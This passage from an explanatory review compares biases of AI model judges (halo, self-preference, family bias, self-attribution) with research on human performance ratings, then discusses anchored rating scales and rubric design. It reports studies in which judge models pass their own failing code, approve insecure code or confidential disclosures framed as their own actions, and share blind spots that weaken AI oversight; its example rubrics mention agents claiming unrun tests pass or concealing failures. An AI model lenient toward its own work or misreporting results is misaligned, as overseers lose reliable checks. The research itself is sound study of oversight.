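Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The second comparison was not planned in advance but followed an independent reviewer's objection to the mismatch, and Sunkavalli accepts that a clear negative result in the first test might not have prompted the same check. The evidence gives no good reason to believe that these judges show more halo than trained raters, but it does not establish that they show less. A firmer answer would require a new study with the analysis fixed beforehand and the same form for both groups.

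### Scoring one criterion at a time

If scores written earlier in a reply affect later ones, a developer can ask for each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Portuguese essays. Scoring each of the five criteria separately took 3,750 calls and cut the median residual halo from .31 to .16, with a drop for five of the six judges. This test was also exploratory, but the essays, criteria and judges stayed the same, so it is easier to interpret than the comparison with human raters.

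Some halo remained, as expected from Hu and colleagues' results. A separate call removes the earlier scores from the prompt, but the judge still reads the whole essay. A serious flaw can therefore influence the judge's answer to an unrelated question.

Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judging one criterion per request with judging the whole rubric in one request, using material with human labels. In September 2026 they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once each way on nine sets of work from seven public benchmarks, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Each judge gave a verdict on every criterion both times.

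Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed that the two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. The whole rubric was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two improvements remained significant, with gains of 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, both on essays by learners of English.

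Those gains may come more from less severe scoring than from a change in halo. When judging one criterion at a time, Luna scored the learners' essays 1.28 levels below the human labels on average, and Gemini scored them 0.77 below. With the whole rubric, the gaps shrank to 1.05 and 0.67. Using the whole rubric also raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6% but lowered it on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%.

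Although overall accuracy was similar, Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the items when the method changed. Repeating the whole-rubric requests on a sample of the work changed only 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, so chance does not seem to explain all of the difference.

Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo itself, and human labels are an imperfect standard for deciding whether it matters. In HelpSteer2, one of the sets of chatbot replies, the labels for correctness correlated at .94 with those for overall helpfulness. If the human raters had let a general impression guide both scores, a judge that made the same error would look accurate.

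Separate calls may not be worthwhile for a developer who needs only a ranking. When Feuer and colleagues scored their five criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the failures they found. However, the ranking could stay the same even if the criteria became less closely related, so their result does not contradict Sunkavalli's.

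Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, but it cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Separate judging also slightly increases self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, and can make omissions harder to notice. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Zhang of tasks that required a complete answer. In that study, judges that assessed the whole answer with a detailed rubric did better than judges that checked small criteria separately. A developer could score security and communication in separate calls and use another call to check whether the agent left anything out.

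## Similarity: favouring one's own work and that of related models

Scoring security and communication separately helps little if the judge favours the agent that did the work. Managers may favour employees who seem similar to them, but a model judge can resemble a worker agent far more closely than two people resemble each other. Developers often use the same model to do a task and check the result, and even two different models may share training data and make the same mistakes.

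### Managers and employees who are alike

Appraisal researchers distinguish demographic similarity, such as belonging to the same race, from perceived similarity, a rater's sense of being like the ratee. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) pooled 74 studies of white raters (17,159 ratees) and 14 of Black raters (2,428 ratees). Each group of raters scored its own race higher on average. The average correlation between a ratee's race and rating was .183 for white raters and −.220 for Black raters, where a positive figure means higher ratings for white ratees. The effects were small, accounting for about 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings. They were more likely in real workplaces where Black employees were a small minority.

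These averages do not prove bias, because the ratees may have performed differently and the two groups of raters may have rated different people. *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* used ratings of 8,642 American soldiers and also compared scores that a Black rater and a white rater gave the same soldier. Race and sex had statistically significant effects but explained very little of the variation in scores. In *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers*, Black bosses, peers and subordinates all favoured managers of their own race. White bosses did too, but white subordinates did not. Black raters also gave higher scores than white raters to managers of both races, so some of their apparent favouritism was general leniency.

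Two other studies compared ratings with measured performance. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, found a larger difference between races in ratings than in comparable objective measures, which suggests that some of the difference in ratings came from the raters. But Mracek (2011), in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, found that both supervisors and peers rated minority employees higher than their measured performance warranted, and that supervisors from the majority group did not mark them down. The evidence for demographic similarity bias therefore points to a small effect that varies with the rater and the workplace.

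Perceived similarity seems to matter more. *Effects of supervisor-subordinate similarity on performance evaluations* (Turban, 1985) found that it had a stronger relationship with ratings than demographic similarity or agreement about which behaviours earn a large pay rise. Further analyses led Turban to question whether bias explained this relationship. A supervisor and an employee who think alike may work better together, and a supervisor who admires an employee's work may start to see a resemblance. Harris, Carlson and Zivnuska found a similar pattern in 203 pairs of supervisors and subordinates, though they studied whether each pair agreed about the quality of their relationship, not performance ratings. Liking and a shared perspective helped to predict agreement, even after controlling for demographic similarity.

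### How often judges pass their own failures

A model that gives its own work high scores is not necessarily biased. The work may be good, or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore look only at criteria that the work failed to meet. They then compare the judge's errors on its own work with its errors on the work of unrelated models:

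overestimation ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

Both shares are false acceptance rates, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator excludes the judge's own family. For family bias, the numerator is instead the judge's average rate for its relatives.

GPT-5, for example, wrote programs that failed 337 tests, but as the judge it marked 128 of these failures (38.0%) as passes. It passed an average of only 1.88% of each unrelated model's failures, so the ratio of the two rates was about 20. Gemma 3 12B was a much more lenient judge but showed no self-preference. It passed 59.7% of its own failures and 61.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 0.97.

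These programs were solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Twelve models wrote solutions, and each model then judged whether every solution would pass each of the benchmark's tests. Pombal and colleagues could check the verdicts against the actual test results. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. The table shows one judge from each family, and its last column shows the results of a committee of all five.

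| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio, judge alone | Ratio, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Family bias was also strong in the GPT models. GPT-5 passed GPT-oss 120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-oss 120B passed GPT-5's failures about 9 times as often. GPT-oss 120B passed its own failures only about 6 times as often as those of unrelated models.

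A large ratio does not always mean a large change in the final score. GPT-5 rarely failed, so its 128 wrong passes were only 2.3% of the 5,685 tests. A very lenient judge cannot have a ratio far above 1. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of unrelated models' failures. Even if it had passed all of its own failures, its ratio would have been only 1.04. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30).

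Objective criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference, although they make it easy to measure. Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria ranging from factual accuracy to tone. No program can check most of these criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so Llama was harder on its own failures than on others'.

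The researchers also converted the verdicts into scores out of 100 and removed each judge's general leniency. After this adjustment, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Some of GPT-5's 4.6 points may not be self-preference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also overrated GPT-5's answers, by 1.9 points. But the reference standard probably also masks some bias, because the five models included a relative of every judge. When the researchers left out the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss 120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

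### A committee from five families

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges from different families could correct one another by forming a committee of five, which passed a criterion if at least three members did. On LiveCodeBench, this significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen3 235B. On IFEval, most ratios also fell, but none of those drops was individually significant.

The committee's results also help to explain GPT-5's extreme ratio. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so the committee could pass a GPT-5 failure only if at least two models from other families agreed. Yet the committee passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models, and it passed Llama 4 Maverick's and Gemma 3 27B's less than half as often. Part of the ratio must therefore reflect how convincing a model's failures are to any judge. Li's study of coding agents, which found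 that judges accept better agents' failures more readily, is consistent with this.

A committee also cannot correct mistakes that most of its members share. On tests that all twelve models had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more often than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.154). The correct verdict was always "fail", so only shared errors can explain this agreement.

### A regression with human scores

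The overestimation ratio needs verdicts on separate criteria. For graded scores, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to account for an answer's quality. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f

The constant a measures the judge's general leniency, and b measures how closely its scores follow human scores. The term s applies only when the judge wrote the answer, so it measures self-preference. The term f applies only to answers from models related to the judge, so it measures family bias. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5 each. The judge then gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

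Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate one another's answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy. Three trained people also rated every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

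The self-preference was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed by about 0.02. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers controlled for answer length or replaced the human scores with those of unrelated models.

This method treats any difference between a judge's taste and people's taste as possible favouritism. If a judge writes in a certain style and values that style more than people do, the regression counts the extra points as self-preference. Errors in the human scores can also inflate the estimate, because they leave some of the true difference in quality unexplained.

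### When a good model prefers its own answers

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Comparing its verdicts with a reference standard deals with much of this problem, but researchers may still mistake guesses for self-preference. A judge that could not answer a question correctly may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and it will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance.

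Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the other model's, and measured the probability that the judge would choose the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

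On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, leaving 19.3 points of self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported. The effect disappeared or reversed in 44% of the experiments and was no longer statistically significant in half of them.

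The control also changes which models look most biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate three outside models gave them. By this measure, Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B by only 2.1. When Roytburg and colleagues tested the 0.5B model on the same benchmark, it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers just as often, so it was close to guessing. Qwen2.5 32B chose its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 points more often than it chose other models'.

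The 89.6% figure applies to studies that count all of a judge's votes for its own inferior answers, and any fallible judge will sometimes vote this way. It does not mean that self-preference is negligible in every judge. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other models' work, although the other models may have failed on different problems.

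To control for that difference, they compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly marked its own failures as passes 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. On HealthBench, similar comparisons gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, matching the tests for difficulty did not remove the bias, and Roytburg and colleagues also found that it persisted in several of the larger models they tested.

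### The same patch in the judge's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the work the same and changed its place in the conversation, so differences in quality cannot explain a change in the rating. In the ordinary format, the user sent a piece of code and asked the model to rate it. In another, the code appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it within one reply.

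The researchers measured how well GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its faulty ones. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen working patch would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The result was 0.99 in the ordinary format, but it fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so lowering every score by the same amount would not have restored the separation.

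This is self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues found to some degree in all ten models they studied, though not on every task. In one test, it made a judge five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the ordinary format, but as 0 when the disclosure was presented as the model's own action. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

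Merely stating who wrote the code had little effect. The researchers told judges that they had written a patch themselves, told them that another model had written it, or mentioned no author. Each model's average ratings in the three cases usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Developers therefore cannot expect to remove the bias by telling a judge that someone else wrote its earlier message. Moving the work into a fresh conversation is simple and much more effective.

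The format did not cause the bias by itself either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though it had written them, it separated working from faulty patches as well as it did in the ordinary format, with a score of 0.99. On coding tasks the bias was strongest when the model really had written the work, although in some computer-use tests it also appeared when the actions were another author's. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the bias and then deploy the judge to check its own work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is still unclear how large the effect is in long agent runs.

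### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can favour another model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, simply because the two make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes. For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so chance agreement is 0.653.

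Suppose both models are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, choosing the same wrong option on 9 of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.79, and the similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.39. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 10, observed agreement would have been 0.70 and the similarity only 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, would give 0.38 in both cases because it depends only on whether each model is right or wrong.

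CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives each option. Observed agreement then becomes the chance that an answer drawn from one model's probabilities would match an answer drawn from the other's, averaged over the questions. This avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives an option 49% and the other 51%. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a negative figure means they agree less.

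Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the similarity between 9 judges and 39 other models. They then asked the models 8,707 of the questions without the options, and had each judge mark the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of .84. Similar models may also have been more accurate, so the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version. The correlations fell to between .35 and .65 but remained significant for every judge.

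In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. This control is imperfect because a model's accuracy may change when it has to write out an answer. The study does not prove that similarity caused the higher marks, but the result is consistent with the pattern of shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

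Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If the trend continues, developers will find it harder to choose a judge that detects what the worker agent missed.

### Why judges favour related work

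Judges may favour their own work because it is familiar. A model usually finds its own output predictable, and earlier research suggests that judges give predictable text higher scores. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing a judge's own work only with other work that was about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the average ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore cannot account for the whole effect on code, but it may account for most of it on the other two benchmarks. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable results.

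Changing the style of the text also reduces self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting made the judge's own answer both less familiar and harder to recognise, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Roytburg and colleagues showed that Chen and colleagues' measure also counts guesses as self-preference.

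There is some direct evidence that judges favour work they recognise as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). But the outputs a judge recognises may also be those most typical of its own errors. Self-recognition also cannot explain why GPT-oss 120B was more generous to GPT-5's failures than to its own.

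Shared blind spots explain that case more easily, and they also explain much of the other family bias. The gap in knowledge that made a model write a faulty program can also stop that model, or a closely related one, from seeing the fault. Hiding the author's name would not help. Shared blind spots are probably the most important of the three explanations on tasks with right and wrong answers. This is because Goel and colleagues found the pattern across unrelated families, and the five judges in Pombal and colleagues' committee also shared errors.

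Blind spots cannot explain self-attribution bias, because GPT-5 identified its faulty patches almost perfectly when they appeared in the user's message. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to how people tend to defend decisions they have already made. They did not identify its cause inside the models, but the presence of the model's own work in its own turn seems to matter more than any statement about who wrote it.

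## Behaviourally anchored scales and rubrics

A judge is less likely to excuse its own mistakes when the work is moved into a fresh conversation, but it still has to decide what a 3 or a 5 means. Managers rating employees face the same problem, and from the 1960s personnel psychologists tried to solve it by redesigning the rating form. Their best-known design is the behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS), which illustrates points on the scale with concrete examples of behaviour.

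### How experts build an anchored scale

Smith and Kendall (1963) introduced the method in *Retranslation of Expectations*, where they built scales for rating nurses. If a developer used it for coding agents, engineers who know the work would start by naming and defining the dimensions, such as "checks its work before reporting" and "communicates clearly". They would then write down incidents, which are specific things they have seen agents do well, passably or badly.

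A second group of engineers receives the incidents without their dimensions and assigns each one to a dimension. Suppose the developer keeps an incident only if at least 60% of the group assign it to the same dimension. If five out of ten engineers put "lists every changed file in its final message" under checking and the other five put it under communication, the developer drops the incident as ambiguous.

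Experts then rate how effective each remaining incident is, here from 1 to 7, and its average rating becomes its place on the scale. The developer also drops incidents whose ratings vary too much, for example those with a standard deviation above 1.5. Suppose the incident is "reruns every test after each one-line edit". Five experts give it a 6 because it is thorough, and five give it a 2 because it wastes time. The average of 4 would put it in the middle of the scale, where none of them thinks it belongs, but its standard deviation is 2, so it goes. Three of the surviving incidents might look like this:

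| Place on the scale | Anchor for "checks its work before reporting" |
|---|---|
| 6.7 | Writes a test that reproduces the reported bug, runs all the tests after the fix, and reports the one that still fails |
| 4.1 | Runs the existing tests for the file it changed, but never tries the case the user reported |
| 1.2 | Reports that all tests pass without having run any |

The rater compares an agent's behaviour with the anchors, even if none describes exactly what the agent did. For example, an agent that ran all the tests but never reproduced the bug might get a 5.

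Building behaviourally anchored scales is slow work. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes a project on military officers that collected and analysed more than 3,000 incidents. Measurement experts also worried that such collections leave out important behaviour and describe incidents too vaguely to show how effective the behaviour was.

### What anchors did for human raters

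Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the early research in 1975 and concluded that the strength of a BARS may lie mainly in its dimensions, not in the behaviours that mark its points. The people who build the scale have to agree on what the job consists of, and a plain seven-point numerical scale could use the same dimensions.

*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* tested the dimensions separately from the anchors. Thirty graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them. One form was a full BARS, another had the same dimensions without the anchors, and a third had dimensions chosen beforehand by the researchers. Leniency appeared on all three forms, but there was some evidence that the BARS dimensions reduced it and made the scores depend more on which professor the students were rating. Because the study included only three professors,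 it gives modest support to the view that the dimensions matter most.

*Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975) suggests that anchors themselves improve ratings. Twenty-three US Navy officers rated their subordinates on anchored scales, on scales with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors, and on scales of personal traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better than both alternatives on three of four measures.

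Anchors can also make ratings worse when an organisation borrows them from elsewhere. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales Are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compared a borrowed scale with a simpler numerical one. Raters agreed slightly more on the borrowed scale and felt more confident, but on the simpler scale they were less lenient and better at telling employees apart. The researchers suggest this may be because the raters had no part in building the borrowed scale and some of its anchors may not have suited the new workplace. A model judge usually has no part in building its rubric either. A developer who copies anchors written for bug fixes into a rubric for research summaries also gives the judge anchors that don't suit the work.

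Landy and Farr's 1980 review found no unequivocal evidence for any one format. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts that the review also called for a moratorium on format research. Kingstrom and Bass reviewed the comparisons again in 1981. BARS ratings could still be unreliable and lenient, and could fail to separate one dimension from another.

However, most of these studies judged a format by whether it reduced leniency, halo and similar signs of error. Gorman (2021) points out that the case against rating formats is based almost entirely on such measures, which are poor indicators of rating quality. Murphy and Balzer's pooled results support this objection. Gorman also notes that Landy himself lifted the moratorium in 2009. The research therefore gives little reason to expect large gains from anchors, but it did not properly test whether anchors make ratings more accurate.

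One explanation for the disappointing results may not apply to language models. Research reviewed by the National Research Council suggests that supervisors remember employees by broad traits, such as maturity or initiative, so a supervisor filling in a behavioural form may be reconstructing what the employee probably did from a general impression. A model judge has the trajectory in its prompt and can compare it directly with the anchors.

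### Lists of criteria

Many developers give their judges a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of a scale. For the coding agent, the criteria might be whether it ran the existing tests, tried the reported case, and truthfully reported any remaining failures. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and ordinary software adds up the points. On a BARS, the judge instead gives one rating for the whole dimension.

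A list makes it easier to see why an agent lost points, but it also fixes in advance how the points combine. Suppose one agent runs the existing tests and tries the reported case, but conceals a failure. Another tries the case and reports truthfully, but skips the tests. Each meets two of the three criteria, so they get the same score. On a BARS, experts could place concealment near the bottom of the scale, whatever else the agent did.

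Developers can give the criteria different weights, but they may choose the weights badly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined rubrics that human experts had written for two sets of agent tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. The panel that decided what was essential consisted of five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5, so real experts might disagree. The researchers also measure how cheaply a response can fail something important:

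score kept after failing one essential criterion = 1 − weight of that criterion / total weight

This simple form assumes that no criterion subtracts points. An agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is essential.

Asking a language model to check the rubric may not help much. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 rubrics in eight known ways, for example by merging criteria, adding vague language or deleting a requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to name the fault or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified 75.0% of the faults from measured properties of the criteria, though it had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with the original.

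Lists of criteria also don't remove self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues' results on programs and instructions showed.

### Anchors for model judges

Some developers already give their judges anchored scales. *Cardiologent* (2026), a system that assesses heart-rhythm disorders, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge and describes every grade in words. Its developers say that this makes scores reproducible, but they did not test this. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o rated surgeons' comments to trainees from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using a rubric with definitions and examples based on a behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS). The researchers had the model score each comment again to check its consistency, but this does not show whether a plainer scale would have worked as well.

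No published experiment seems to have given model judges the same dimensions with and without behavioural anchors, as the Navy study did with officers. The closest is *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked physics essays without guidance, with a mark scheme, or with the scheme and some essays that had already been marked.

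Without the marked essays, the models gave lower marks than people did. The marked essays brought their scores much closer to the human ones, but even with both the scheme and the marked essays, every model's rank correlation with human marks was between −0.02 and 0.11, and none was distinguishable from zero. A judge can get closer to human marks on average just by learning where most of them fall. If the human marks were unreliable, no judge could have matched their order well. Still, the result suggests that examples can correct a judge's severity without helping it recognise better work.

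*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) converts written survey answers into numbers without using a model judge. It compares each answer's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, with the embeddings of statements for each point on the scale. Statements that described behaviour in natural language worked substantially better than formal survey wording. This benefit may not carry over to model judges, which read the scale and generate a score instead of comparing embeddings.

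### Which scale and how much detail

The broadest comparison of judge designs, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), combined ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with four numerical scales and three prompts. Each of the 120 combinations rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the scores with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. The middle one added fuller instructions and three examples, and the longest also described the points on the scale and included scoring principles, reasoning steps and more examples.

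Most designs worked well. With every score converted to a 1-to-7 scale, a design's average score differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on average. But changing the scale alone moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, mainly because of the scale from −3 to 3. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but a judge may take 0 to mean "not toxic", and 0 converts to 4. Judges using that scale overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Among the other three scales, the average difference was only 0.07.

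More detailed prompts improved the toxicity ratings. The average size of the bias fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from .910 to .916 with the middle prompt and to .941 with the longest, so most of the gain came after the first examples were added. Descriptions of the points on the scale may explain this, but the longest prompt also added other guidance. Much of the improvement came from correcting the misunderstanding of the −3-to-3 scale, which a developer could avoid by choosing another scale. On sentiment, where people agreed more about the right scores, the prompt made almost no difference to agreement.

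The number of points on the scale seems to matter less than whether their meaning is clear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found somewhat smaller errors on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales than on the two seven-point scales, although one of those was the faulty −3-to-3 scale. Li and colleagues favoured the 0-to-5 scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* and found the weakest agreement between models and people on the 0-to-10 scale. Which model judges best also depends on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale.

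The models also judged 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to difficult exam questions. Each judge saw the correct answer, so the task was mostly to compare two answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. False acceptances made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not false acceptance rates. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones. With the longest, the split would be 11 and 10. Accuracy hardly changed, so the detailed prompt mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. That helps if the judge decides which code a company releases, but it matters less in a task where both errors are equally harmful.

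The choice of model had a larger effect than the prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were almost all false acceptances, perhaps because a related model had written the answers. The reference standard came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers treated that verdict as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the designs made would have counted as correct.

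### The order of the grades and the names of the scores

Some features of a rubric should have no effect on scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe testing a financial assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers changed.

They then tested five judges on four benchmarks with 5,421 responses in total. The normal prompt listed the grade descriptions from 1 to 5. Other versions listed the same descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The researchers counted how often a response's score changed.

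| Judge | Share of scores that changed, lowest | Share of scores that changed, highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 39% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28% | 46% |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o saw the grades in descending order on the largest benchmark, 23.6% of its scores changed, by about 1.2 points on average. The researchers had minimised the randomness in the judges' output, but identical requests can still produce different scores, so chance may account for some of the changes.

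Changing the prompt can change a judge's scores without making them worse. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was .567 with the normal prompt and between .563 and .595 with the others. Qwen3 8B was more sensitive to the prompt. On a smaller benchmark, random order cut its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from .664 to .514. The researchers recommend trying unusual formats, such as descending order or letter grades, because some of them improved some judges. But many of the gains were small, and a format that helps one judge may hurt another. Roman numerals, for example, tended to help GPT-4o and hurt the Qwen models.

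Adding a reference answer with its score had a larger effect. When the prompt included one answer scored between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other responses similar scores. An answer with the full 5 points did not pull scores towards it in the same way, and judges given one were among the most accurate. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore advise developers to use only a full-mark answer as the reference.

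That advice conflicts with a BARS, which also needs examples of poor and middling work. But the judges saw only one reference answer at a time. With examples from the whole scale, the pull towards the low ones might balance the pull towards the high ones, or the judge might copy the score of whichever example looked most similar to the work being rated. The experiment does not show which would happen.

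### Rewriting a rubric from real outcomes

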